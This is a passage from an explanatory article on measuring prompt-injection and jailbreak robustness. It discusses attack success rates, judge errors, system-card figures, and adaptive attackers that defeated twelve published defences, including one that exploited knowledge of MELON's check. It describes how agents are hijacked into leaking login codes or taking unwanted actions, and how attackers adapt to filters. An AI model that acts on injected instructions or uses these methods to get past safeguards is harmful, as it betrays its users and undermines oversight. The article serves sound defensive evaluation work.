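One success is enough to show that a flaw exists. If the login code arrives at the attacker's address, the assistant can leak login codes, even if it behaves correctly on the next run. But the success has to be genuine. In *Non-Deterministic Nature of Prompt Injection*, Selvi (2024) of the security company NCC Group warns that a model may respond to an attack by inventing a list of secret instructions, which a tester could mistake for a leak. Selvi also shows an injection that failed at first but worked when repeated. A tester used to SQL injection would have stopped after the failure and declared the application safe. Selvi therefore advises testers to repeat each payload several times and verify every apparent success.

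A single success is weak evidence of how often an attack works. That rate affects how urgent a repair is and whether a report qualifies for a bounty (OpenAI, for example, asks for a 50% success rate). The Princeton researchers run each task five times to measure an agent's consistency. Five runs would be too few to reliably find a rare hijack, because an attack that works on 8% of attempts fails five times in a row about 66% of the time.

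Some of the apparent randomness can also come from the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attempt succeeded. Monteuuis and colleagues describe a jailbreak that worked in only five of ten repeats and so looks unreliable. In their experiments, where the judge was another language model, success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points when an attack needed ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to 0, so the inconsistency came from the judge. The email case is easier to judge because an ordinary program can check whether the code left the mailbox.

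It takes more evidence to show that a flaw is gone. Suppose the false invoice worked 8% of the time, the developer ships a patch, and the next ten attempts fail. Even if the patch did nothing, ten attempts in a row would fail 43% of the time. The tester would need 36 straight failures to bring that probability below 5%. For an attack that worked 0.5% of the time, the tester would need 598, and at regreSSHion's odds, about 30,000. In general, the number needed is about 3/p, where p is the attack's success rate before the patch. Even then, the patch might only have made the attack succeed less often. If it cut the rate from 8% to 1%, the attack would still fail 36 times in a row about 70% of the time.

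OpenSSH's developers could tell that their repair worked by reading the program and seeing that the alarm code no longer did the risky work, without needing to see 30,000 attacks fail. An email agent's operator can have the same kind of certainty after removing the send tool, because the framework then has no way to send the login code. If the developer instead trains the model to ignore such instructions, there is no line of code to check, so the main evidence is repeated testing, which covers only the wordings the testers thought to try.

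## What does an attack success rate tell us?

Repeated testing produces an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts, or of attack goals, that a judge counts as successful. Developers cite these rates as evidence that a new model is safer than the last one, and researchers cite them as evidence that a new attack works better than an old one. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) argues that the rates often don't support such conclusions. Its examples are jailbreaks, but most of the reasoning also applies to injections.

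### How testers arrive at a rate

To measure an attack success rate for the email assistant, a tester lists some goals an attacker might have, such as leaking a login code, deleting a message or forwarding a contract. For each goal, the tester makes one or more attempts, either repeating one payload or trying different ones. The assistant runs under particular settings, including its system prompt, its temperature and any filters around the model. A judge marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and the tester combines the marks into a single number, a step called aggregation.

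The same test results can give very different attack success rates depending on how they are aggregated. If a tester tries 20 goals ten times each and 12 of the 200 attempts succeed, the rate per attempt is 6%. If all 12 successes fall on the same three goals, the attacker has reached three of the 20 goals, so the rate per goal is 15%. Both figures are correct, and a paper could call either one the attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues consider the name misleading because published jailbreak rates usually give the share of goals reached, not the share of attacks that worked. They also found that papers often define the rate ambiguously and that the published code often omits the calculation.

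### Comparing like with like

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the quantities behind the two rates are comparable. A drug trial would fail this condition if it compared two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the standard one. Even if the rates were 65% and 40%, they wouldn't show that the new treatment was better. The second condition is measurement validity, which means that each rate accurately measures the quantity it is supposed to measure. Running more tests reduces the error due to chance, but it can't fix a failure of either condition.

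Their main example of incoherence is a comparison that Yangsibo Huang and colleagues published in 2023, using Meta's model Llama 2. An existing method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), searches for a string of odd characters that makes the model comply when added to a harmful request. Huang and colleagues proposed Generation Exploitation, which varies the model's sampling settings instead. They reported success rates of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG.

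However, the two methods had very different numbers of chances to produce a harmful output. GCG ran its search for 500 steps on each request, and the researchers drew a single output using the final string. For Generation Exploitation, they drew eight outputs at each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. If each output had an independent 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 would be harmful about 98% of the time. The comparison therefore can't show which method is more effective. A fairer comparison would have tried 392 of the strings from GCG's search.

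Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on two Llama 2 models, drawing 49 outputs per request at every setting. The one-shot success rate stayed at about 20% for all but the highest temperatures, while the chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature. A higher temperature made many requests less likely to succeed on a given try, but it raised others from practically no chance to a small one. Over 49 tries, those requests became likely to succeed at least once.

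Simply repeating a request can even rival elaborate attacks. The team took 160 requests that Chu and colleagues had written for a large comparison of jailbreaks, and sent each one, unchanged, 50 times to a small Llama 2 model at a temperature of 2.0. The judge counted at least one success for 83% of the requests. Chu and colleagues had reported 31% for a single try of each request, and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods at about 50 tries. Most of the other methods scored below 60% on this model. The two teams used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. Llama 2 is also years out of date, and the result doesn't show how well repetition works on the models of late 2026. Still, anyone who reports a best-of-50 rate for a new attack should first check that the attack beats sending the bare request 50 times.

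### When the test or the judge is wrong

Even when two attack success rates count the same thing, they can mislead if the requests are badly chosen, because a model that answers a harmless request hasn't failed. Chu and colleagues used 160 supposedly harmful requests, but some were innocuous, such as one for advice on using adult dating apps. They concluded that jailbreaks succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the category of political activities, despite OpenAI's ban on them. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category and found that complying with one would clearly break the policy, seven were borderline and two were harmless.

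Judges also make mistakes, and the effect on the rate is easy to calculate. Let α be the true success rate. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it marks as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it wrongly marks as successes. The expected ASR is then:

E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that attackers break exactly half the time. On system A, the judge detects 76% of successful attacks (the TPR) and wrongly counts 16% of failed attacks as successes (the FPR). On system B, the TPR is 90% and the FPR is 30%. The expected measured success rates are therefore 46% for A and 60% for B, so A looks much safer although the two are equally easy to break. The judge is about 80% accurate on both systems, so reporting its accuracy would not reveal the problem.

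The choice of judge can even reverse which of two models looks safer. Andriushchenko and colleagues scored the same kind of jailbreak with two judges. With a rule-based judge, the jailbreak worked on 24% of goals for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a judge based on ChatGPT, the figures were 64% and 36%.

False positives matter most when real successes are rare, as they now are for some agents. If attacks succeed 0.1% of the time and the judge counts 1% of failed attacks as successes, the measured attack success rate (ASR) is about 1.1%, and roughly ten out of eleven reported successes are false. A tester who knows the judge's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) can estimate the true success rate as (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR). But finding those rates requires checking the judge against careful human decisions for each system separately, which jailbreak studies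 rarely do.

Injection tests can often avoid the problem by using an ordinary program as the judge, as in the email case. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, it used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to grade attacks on its browser agent. The grader identified nearly all the successful attacks but also counted some failed ones as successes, so the reported rate was, if anything, too high. For its tests of the next model, Opus 4.6, Anthropic used a program in the test environment to check whether the injected action had taken place.

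### Ten tries at the same door

Anthropic published these tests in system cards, which are developers' reports on how they tested a new model. The security company Gray Swan ran one of the tests on Opus 4.5, using strong attacks that had worked on several models in a public competition. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, at least one of ten attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time, and at least one of 100 succeeded 63% of the time. If attempts were independent and each had a 4.7% chance of success, the rate would be 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100.

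The measured rates are lower because 4.7% is an average over goals of very different difficulty. Repetition helps only with goals that some attack in the set can reach. Suppose that attacks never succeed on 37% of goals and that each attempt on the other 63% has a 7.5% chance of success. The average success rate would then be 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after 100, which is almost exactly what Gray Swan found. Other mixtures would fit too. Whenever the chance of success differs between goals, the rate after several attempts is lower than the simple formula predicts.

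US government researchers had seen the same pattern in January 2025, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute. They repeated each attack 25 times against an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached nearly 100%.

In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) measured how much success rates vary between attacks. They had GPT-4o write 384 attacks on a simulated application, which also ran on GPT-4o, and launched each attack 50 times. One large group of attacks had success rates near zero, while others worked much more often. Trying each attack once would have given about the same average success rate, but it would not have shown this difference, because a single success or failure may not be typical of an attack.

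The team then tested whether the repeated runs contained useful information. They picked pairs of similar attacks with very different success rates and gave them to GPT-4o, which used the contrast to write better instructions for generating attacks. The resulting attacks succeeded more often than the originals and more often than attacks developed in the same way from single tries. This is evidence against the claim that chance makes a result uninformative, because an attack's success rate helped to predict which other attacks would work. The evidence is limited because GPT-4o was also the judge and the experiment had only one target.

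Successes can be even more concentrated. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 in 14 scenarios where the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan, made 200 attempts on each. With extended thinking, a setting in which the model writes out its reasoning before acting, about 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in the same scenario. If every attempt had an independent 0.54% chance of success, we would expect at least one success in about nine of the 14 scenarios. In the one vulnerable scenario, about 7.5% of attempts succeeded, and a developer would learn more from examining that scenario than from the average.

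For both reasons, testers can't reliably calculate the rate after k attempts from a one-shot rate and have to measure it directly. For a system with one serious weak spot, neither rate describes the risk to a particular user.

### One model, many rates

A model has different rates on different surfaces, meaning the kinds of environment in which it works. Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6 with extended thinking and no extra safeguards varied enormously:

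| Surface | Share of single attempts that succeeded | Share of scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0% | 0% within 200 attempts |
| Computer use | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 attempts |
| Browser | 0.29% | 2.06% within 10 attempts |

Safeguards lowered the computer-use figures to 9.7% and 57.1%. The first two rows of the table differ in both scenarios and attacker, so the table doesn't show how much of the gap between them comes from the surface and how much from the attacker. Opus 4.5 with extended thinking had an attack success rate of 0% on the computer-use test, so Anthropic asked Gray Swan for a stronger version of Shade for that surface. Against the original version, Opus 4.6 with extended thinking also had a rate of 0%. VentureBeat described the contrast between the two rows as what happens when someone moves the same attack from a coding environment to a graphical one, which wasn't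 quite what Anthropic tested.

The browser row also has a different denominator. Anthropic counted only injections that reached the model, because some models never opened the page that contained one. This is a sensible way to measure how a model responds to an attack, but a user's overall risk also depends on how often the agent encounters one.

A later test allows a comparison of models from several companies. Gray Swan collected indirect prompt injections from its competitions, removed duplicates, kept attacks that worked on many models, and used them against models that had not taken part. The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds in one attempt and within 15, according to Anthropic's card for Opus 5 and its later card for Claude Fable 5.1.

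| Model | Earlier version: 28 scenarios, 1,130 attacks | Later version: 37 scenarios, 1,804 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5%, then 5.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2%, then 2.0% | 0.4%, then 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 0.6%, then 6.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 0.1%, then 1.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1%, then 20.0% | – |

Opus 5 has two reported attack success rates, 2.0% on an earlier version of the test and 4.8% on a later one, although the model had not become easier to hijack. The later version had more scenarios and attacks. It also included a safety feature that Anthropic had left out of the earlier one, a filter that sends requests that might involve hacking to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic does not separate the effects of the two changes, but the filter probably explains only a small part of the increase. Opus 4.8 had scored 5.5% on the earlier version, so the filter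 would have had to reroute about 80% of requests to account for the whole increase. For Fable 5.1, it rerouted 23%.

The fall from 5.5% to 2.0% between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is better evidence of progress, because both models faced the same attacks under the same conditions. Comparing either rate with Fable 5.1's 1.0% would mix changes in the model with changes in the test. Comparisons between companies are also difficult, because Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special protections against injection, while other companies' models may have had safeguards that outsiders couldn't see or turn off. Such safeguards would make Anthropic's competitors look better, so they can't explain Anthropic's lead.

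Attack success rates have to be measured again for each new model. The rate for OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, from 20.8% to 20.0% within 15 attempts, while Anthropic's fell by more than half from one Opus model to the next. We therefore can't assume that Fable 5.1's 1.0% still holds for Fable 5.2, which Anthropic launched on 9 November 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Nor can we assume that GPT-5.6 Sol's 20.0% holds for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra.

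### From 0.56% to 91%

The coding tests of Opus 5 show how much an attack success rate can change while the model stays the same. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 reports that Shade succeeded on 0.56% of attempts in 40 scenarios, with 200 attempts each. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 reports 2.68% for the same attacker against Opus 5. The second test included the switch to Opus 4.8, which handled 57% of the requests that received a valid response. The switch probably caused the increase, because Opus 4.8 had been much easier to attack in the first test, with a success rate of 7.03%.

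Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of Shade for longer, on more varied attacks, and it succeeded on 90.93% of attempts. Fable 5.1 had a higher attack success rate than Opus 5 against the older attacker, at 9.26%, but a lower one against the new attacker, at 56.87%. Neither figure is good evidence of how robust Fable 5.1 itself is, because Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 in the older test and gave every response that was successfully attacked in the newer one. The combined rate is the right one for customers whose requests may be answered by either model, but researchers who want to know whether Anthropic has made its newest model more robust need the rate for Fable 5.1 alone.

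Anthropic also tested probes, which are filters that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. They cut the new attacker's success rate against Opus 5 from 90.93% of attempts to 18.21%. But the attacker still succeeded at least once within 200 attempts in all 40 scenarios, so the probes made no difference by that measure. The per-attempt rate matters more if an attacker can plant only one payload, and the 200-attempt result if they can try that many times without being noticed.

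These rates don't measure how likely an ordinary programmer's agent is to be hijacked. Gray Swan trained Shade on the same 40 scenarios it used for the test. Anthropic also points out that real attackers usually don't know the exact setup they are attacking and risk detection with every attempt.

Small errors in the settings can also change the attack success rate. Gray Swan found that runs it had labelled "without thinking" for the newest Claude models had used thinking, because a default setting had changed. In the first card, Opus 5's computer-use rate without thinking was 0.39% of attempts. The rate was 3.57% after Gray Swan corrected the setting and included the switch to older models.

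### What zero successes prove

The Decoder's headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* is based on a test in which no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. A result of zero limits how high the true rate is likely to be, but does not show that the rate is zero. We can calculate the limit by rearranging the 3/p rule for testing a patch. After n independent trials without a success, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 3/n, meaning that if the true rate were that high, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no successes.

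For 129 scenarios, the bound is about 2.3%. If attackers could break 1% of such scenarios, a test of 129 would still record no successful attacks about 27% of the time. Anthropic made ten attempts per scenario, but 129 is a safer choice of n than 1,290 because attempts on the same web page are not independent, as the concentration of successes in the computer-use test shows. Using all 1,290 attempts would give a bound of 0.23%.

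The zero is also a result for the whole product, not the model alone. Anthropic had turned on auto mode, which combines the probes with a second filter that blocks dangerous actions. Without these safeguards, attacks on Opus 5 with extended thinking succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios. When Anthropic later repeated the test with 110 scenarios, auto mode again stopped every attack on Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, but one attack on Fable 5 succeeded. Red teamers had developed the attacks in that test against an older model, Opus 4.7. The results are good evidence that auto mode blocks attacks of that kind, but they don't show what would happen if the same red teamers spent a month attacking auto mode.

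An attack success rate of zero can make a model look more secure than it is if some attacks were filtered out first. In the test with the new version of Shade, Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of the attacks in them worked. The rule would put the upper bound on the success rate at about 0.1%. However, a filter had already sent about 64% of all requests to Opus 4.8. The filter looks for signs of hacking, so it may well have removed the attacks that were most likely to succeed. The test doesn't show how Fable 5.1 would have handled them.

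An upper bound on the attack success rate can be calculated correctly and still apply only to attacks like those tested. The computer-use test of Opus 4.5 is the clearest example. Anthropic reported no successes within 200 attempts per scenario when the model used extended thinking. If there were 14 scenarios, as in later versions of the test, that makes 2,800 attempts and an upper bound of about 0.1%. A few months later, using a stronger attacker supplied by Gray Swan, Anthropic measured a success rate of 28.0% on the first attempt against the same model.

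### What a usable report has to state

Chouldechova and colleagues don't object to red teaming that only looks for examples of failure. That work doesn't need a rate. Anyone who does publish a rate for others to compare should give the following:

- **The system.** This means the versions of the model and the software around it, the tools, the system prompt, settings such as temperature and thinking, and which safeguards were on. If another model can step in, the report should give separate results for its answers.
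- **The goals.** Readers need to know how many there were, how the testers chose them, and why achieving each one would be a real failure.
- **The attacker.** The report should say what the attacker knew, which system the attacks were developed on, how many attempts were allowed, and whether they repeated one payload or used new ones.
- **The judge.** The report should define success and give the judge's rates of missed successes and false alarms for each system and each type of attack.
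- **The counts.** Successes and attempts for every goal let readers work out the rate per attempt, the rate per goal and the uncertainty for themselves. Chouldechova and colleagues found that without detailed records, it is often impossible to correct a faulty comparison afterwards.

A tester could report the false invoice test in a few sentences. The tester could write that they refined the message on the May version of the assistant, then sent it four times to each of 50 test mailboxes using the June version, with default settings and the spam filter on. The tester would add that a program checked whether the login code left the mailbox, and that it did in 16 of 200 attempts, spread over seven mailboxes. The developer could then repeat the test on the July version and see whether the success rate had fallen.

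## How are defences tested against attackers who adapt?

Suppose the July version of the email assistant has a new filter, and the false invoice now fails 200 times out of 200. This is a static test, which replays a fixed list of known attacks, here only the invoice. A real attacker would keep changing the wording based on what happened. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and alters the attack in response to it. A filter that blocks every attack in a static test may barely slow them down.

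Developers often test a filter on the same sort of attacks they used to build it. A filter trained on a thousand published injections learns what those texts have in common, such as blunt orders to disregard earlier instructions. A polite invoice that gives a plausible business reason for forwarding the code has none of those features, so the filter may miss it. In most uses of machine learning, a model that has learned its examples too closely still handles ordinary cases, but an attacker looks for the cases it handles badly. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) argues that benchmarks with preset goals and unchanging attacks give developers a false sense of security.

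### The lesson from image classifiers

Researchers had already faced this problem with image classifiers, programs that label what is in a picture. In the early 2010s, they found that small, deliberate changes to an image could make a classifier mislabel it. They then proposed many defences. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) recall in *The Attacker Moves Second* that other researchers regularly broke the ones published at top conferences, using variants of simple, known attacks. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods for detecting altered images.

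The usual attack computes a gradient, which shows how changing each pixel would affect the classifier's answer, and uses it to alter the image towards a wrong label. Some defences only made the gradient useless, so this attack failed, but images that the classifier would mislabel still existed and a different attack could find them. Developers did achieve meaningful robustness with one approach, which was to generate new attacks against the current state of the classifier throughout its training instead of preparing a fixed set beforehand. This protected only against the types of alteration used in training.

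The assumption that attackers know how a defence works predates computers. In an 1883 essay on military ciphers, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even when the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key stays secret. An army can replace a stolen key much more easily than a whole cipher system. The same reasoning applies to the email assistant. Its developers, former employees and business customers may all know how the filter works, and anyone with an account can learn a lot about it by seeing which messages fail.

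### Twelve defences, four kinds of attacker

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, complained that researchers working on language models had forgotten this lesson. Most papers tested a defence on old attack prompts, or with a general-purpose attack program that had little computing power and was not adapted to the defence. For each of 12 published defences, the team picked the attacks most likely to work.

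The defences belong to four families. Prompting defences add text to the model's input. Spotlighting, for example, uses markers to separate trusted text from the rest, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. Training defences teach the model using examples of attacks. Filters are separate models that inspect the main model's input or output. Secret-knowledge defences rely on a check the attacker isn't supposed to know about. One of these, MELON, runs the agent a second time but replaces the user's request with a harmless request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool call again, the instruction to make it probably came from the outside text.

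All the attacks use the same loop. The attacker proposes some text, runs it against the defended system, scores the result, keeps the most promising candidates and revises them. The four kinds of attacker differ mainly in how they come up with the text:

- Gradient attacks use the model's internal calculations to decide which tokens to replace. They are unreliable on language models, because text can change only a whole token at a time.
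- In reinforcement learning, an attacking model makes several tries, and training then makes its higher-scoring tries more likely in future.
- In the search attack, a language model rewrites the best earlier candidates while another model grades them from 1 to 10. The search could query the target up to 800 times per scenario.
- More than 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls after each submission.

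The table shows how often the automated attacks succeeded. Where two were used, it gives the better result.

| Family | Defence | Meant to stop | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Injections | Above 95% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Injections | Above 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | Jailbreaks | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Injections | 100% |
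| Training | MetaSecAlign | Injections | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI | Injections | 90% |
| Filter | PromptGuard | Injections | 94% |
| Filter | PIGuard | Injections | 71% |
| Filter | Model Armor | Injections | 90% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Injections | Every case |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | Injections | 95% |

The original papers for most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero. Under static attacks, the rates for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching were as low as about 1%. The reported rate for MetaSecAlign was 2%. The MELON result shows how much a defence can depend on attackers not knowing how it works. The search reached a 76% success rate when the attacking model had no information about MELON's second run. The rate rose to 95% when the model had a description of how MELON worked and could write text that had a different effect when the agent was only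 summarising.

People did better than the automated search. On the 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one participant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. The best individual who tried all 29 reached 75%. The comparison favours the participants as a group, since many people worked on each scenario and the search ran only once, but it suggests that a person may still defeat a defence that survives an automated attack.

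### What the figures leave out

The search attack's success rates are measured per scenario, not per payload, so 95% means that in 95% of scenarios at least one payload worked within 800 queries. In the competition, fewer than 1% of submissions succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting, but at least one did.

The 12 rates can't be used to rank the defences either. Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test where they could, so the jailbreak defences were tested on different tasks from the agent defences, and StruQ and Data Sentinel were tested on tasks without tools. The attackers also had help that a stranger attacking by email might not get. For instance, when the search attacked a filter, it received the filter's confidence score after each try. The team did not estimate how much money or working time an attack would take, because it wanted to know only whether each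 defence could be broken.

The underlying model matters as much as the defence. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search succeeded in 100% of scenarios without a defence and 99% with Spotlighting, so Spotlighting made almost no difference. On GPT-5 Mini, it succeeded in 75% without a defence and 47% with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences add no robustness, but a drop that large across 80 scenarios is unlikely to be luck. They expect that a bigger budget would raise the rates on GPT-5 Mini, which is plausible, but they didn't try it. Testing with only the static attack would have shown none of this, because that attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence.

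*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) later found a smaller gap between static and adaptive attacks. It tested seven known defences on a small model, Qwen3-4B. The highest success rate, averaged across defences, was 21.7% with static attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. On a small Llama model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences that had looked best in static tests, including PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign. As Nasr and colleagues found, adaptive attacks succeeded more often than static ones, but the size of the gap depends on the attacker as well as the defence.

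### Do newer models change the picture?

The models in the 2025 experiments are now old. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and later added Fable 5.1. The study covers jailbreaks, not hijacked agents. An automated attacker worked through 7,826 harmful requests, and an answer counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models rated it harmful.

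Static disguises, such as encoding a request, splitting it up or putting it in a role-play template, succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. An adaptive search that wrote several versions of a request, dropped the weak ones and revised the rest over up to three rounds succeeded on 8.5% and 5.0% of requests respectively. These rates aren't directly comparable, because Franco counted each of six disguises as a separate attempt but a whole search as one. Even if every static success had involved a different request, though, the disguises would have succeeded on only 1.0% of requests for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Fable 5, still far below the rates for the adaptive search.

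Feedback may explain less of this advantage than it seems to. Just over half of the search's successes against the two Fable models came in its first round, when it had little or no feedback to use. Franco also rewrote each request once, without feedback, to add a persuasive reason. This worked on 3.0% of requests for Opus 4.8 and 0.4% for Fable 5, but on 7.6% for Fable 5.1, close to the search's 8.8%. Franco used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1, so the target may not explain the whole increase. Still, new wording without feedback sometimes worked almost as well as the adaptive search. Part of the problem with static tests is that their attacks are old and developers have had time to train against them.

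Prompt injection attacks collected in public competitions now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models, according to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, November 2026). To find out whether this meant prompt injection was solved, the Google DeepMind researchers built a stronger attacker. It uses teams of AI agents, each with a suggested strategy, that search for a payload together. The agents post notes on a shared board and can see the best payloads other teams have found.

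The attack goals were deliberately harmless. In one of the 100 scenarios, the user wants to book a tutoring session and the payload tries to make the agent record a health measurement. A model might refuse a harmful request, such as leaking a password, without detecting that it came from someone other than the user. It has to identify the source to resist a harmless request. Kurakin and colleagues found that even the most robust models they tested were vulnerable to injections, and that all the targets became much less resistant as the attacker became more capable. They had turned off Gemini's external protections, and a model that records an unwanted health measurement might still refuse to forward a login code. The experiment therefore strongly supports the claim that no complete fix exists inside the model, but it is weaker evidence about the danger to users.

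### No successes in 720 runs

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test it commissioned from an outside evaluator, Trajectory Labs, which prepared 72 injection scenarios without showing them to Anthropic and ran each one ten times. With auto mode on, none of the 720 runs succeeded against Claude Opus 5, Fable 5 or Sonnet 5. Johann Rehberger's *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (26 August 2026) reported that a targeted attack hijacked Opus 5 in auto mode in 60 to 80% of a small number of attempts.

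Both results can be correct. Trajectory Labs optimised its attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and then used them on the newer ones. The attacks were new to Opus 5, which makes the test better than replaying a public list, but nobody revised them after they failed against Opus 5 with auto mode. Rehberger set out to defeat Opus 5 with auto mode specifically. The small sample leaves the exact success rate uncertain, but it is enough to show that the rate for a targeted attack can be far from zero.

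The commissioned test also provides little evidence of what auto mode adds. With permission checks bypassed and no additional safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so auto mode had almost nothing left to block. To measure its contribution, a tester would need attacks that regularly get past the model alone.

As in Anthropic's browser tests, repeated runs of one scenario are not independent, so 720 runs of 72 scenarios are not 720 independent trials. If a payload fails once because the model recognises its trick, it will probably fail the next nine times for the same reason. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size. With n runs in groups of m, it is:

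n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ measures how alike runs of the same scenario are, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always agree. The test is equivalent to 720 independent trials at ρ = 0, about 131 at ρ = 0.5, and 72 at ρ = 1. By the 3/n rule, the upper bounds on the true success rate are then 0.4%, 2.3% and 4.2%, respectively. ρ can't be estimated from a test with no successes, so 72 is the cautious choice for n.

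Even 4.2% is a bound only for scenarios like the ones Trajectory Labs wrote, which need not have included anything like Rehberger's attack.

### What a sound test specifies

Testers should first state what the attacker knows. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who can inspect the model's internals, those who see only its outputs and their probabilities, and those who see only the text it produces. Whatever their access to the model, attackers in a test of robustness should normally be given knowledge of the defence. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) presents a protocol for testing defences that control an agent's actions from outside the model. It gives the attacker the full policy those defences enforce.

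A comparison of defences needs to give the attacker the same budget against each one, as *AgentSecBench* (2026) requires. Counting queries may not be enough to measure that budget, because some attacks use far longer prompts than others. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) therefore plots success rates against the average number of tokens per query. Two of the most successful jailbreak methods it tested also used many more tokens than other methods with competitive success rates. Reporting results at several budgets helps readers see whether the success rate levels off or is still rising when the test ends.

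An automated attacker can improve only if it can tell a near miss from a complete failure. Kurakin and colleagues gave a payload 0.4 points for making the agent call the right tool and up to 0.6 more for getting the details right. An attacker that learned only whether it had won would have almost nothing to guide its search. *RAISED* (2026) reports this problem with a training defence that did well in static tests. Under an existing adaptive attack, every payload scored zero for most combinations of model and defence, so the attack had nothing to improve on. The paper does not count this as evidence of robustness. The case resembles the image defences that disabled the standard attack without removing the weakness. A simple precaution is to check that the attacker can beat an undefended model before drawing any conclusion from its failure against a defended one.

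Scoring can also overstate an attack's success. While attacking StruQ, the reinforcement-learning attacker raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, which showed nothing about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked their successful attacks by hand.

Testers should also decide in advance when to stop a test. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran direct injections in campaigns of 500 rounds. The strongest defences that relied on the model's own judgement held for 247 to 277 rounds and then collapsed. If the researchers had stopped after 200 rounds, they could have reported that these defences never broke. Testers who can stop at any time may also be tempted to stop while the result looks good.

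Evaluators who record an attacker's budget and number of successes can calculate how much effort it takes to break a defence. *TRACE* (2026) defines the cost per successful jailbreak as the average effort spent on each goal divided by the share of goals reached. Suppose an attacker uses an average of 20 queries per goal against an unprotected email assistant and reaches 80% of the goals. Each success takes 25 queries. With a filter, the attacker uses 150 queries per goal and reaches 30%, so each success takes 500. *TRACE* divides the second figure by the first to get a robustness index, which here is 20. The success rate fell by less than two thirds, so on its own it would not show that each success now takes 20 times as many queries.

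Some defences do badly by this measure. *PIArena* (2026) found that its attack needed an average of one to two rounds per sample against six of seven defences, and 4.6 against the most resistant, SecAlign++. An attack took about eight seconds of computing time on average, not counting the work of building the attack. If no attack succeeds, the formula would divide by zero, so a tester can report only how much effort the failed attacks took.

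The defence also has drawbacks, and a test that ignores them will favour an agent that does nothing. The protocol for action-level defences also measures how much useful work the agent still completes, how often it asks the user for approval and how much the checks slow it down. In experiments by Nasr and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of its ordinary tasks without a defence but only 39% with the Protect AI filter. The search still got past the filter in 90% of scenarios.

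### Does an unlimited attacker make every defence look worthless?

If testers keep increasing the budget until a defence fails, the result may seem decided in advance. A filter that holds for a month would get the same result as one that fails in eight seconds, so the test wouldn't help a developer choose between them. The test would also seem to confirm Bargury's claim that attackers replace a blocked injection within a day, even though it never measured how long a replacement takes.

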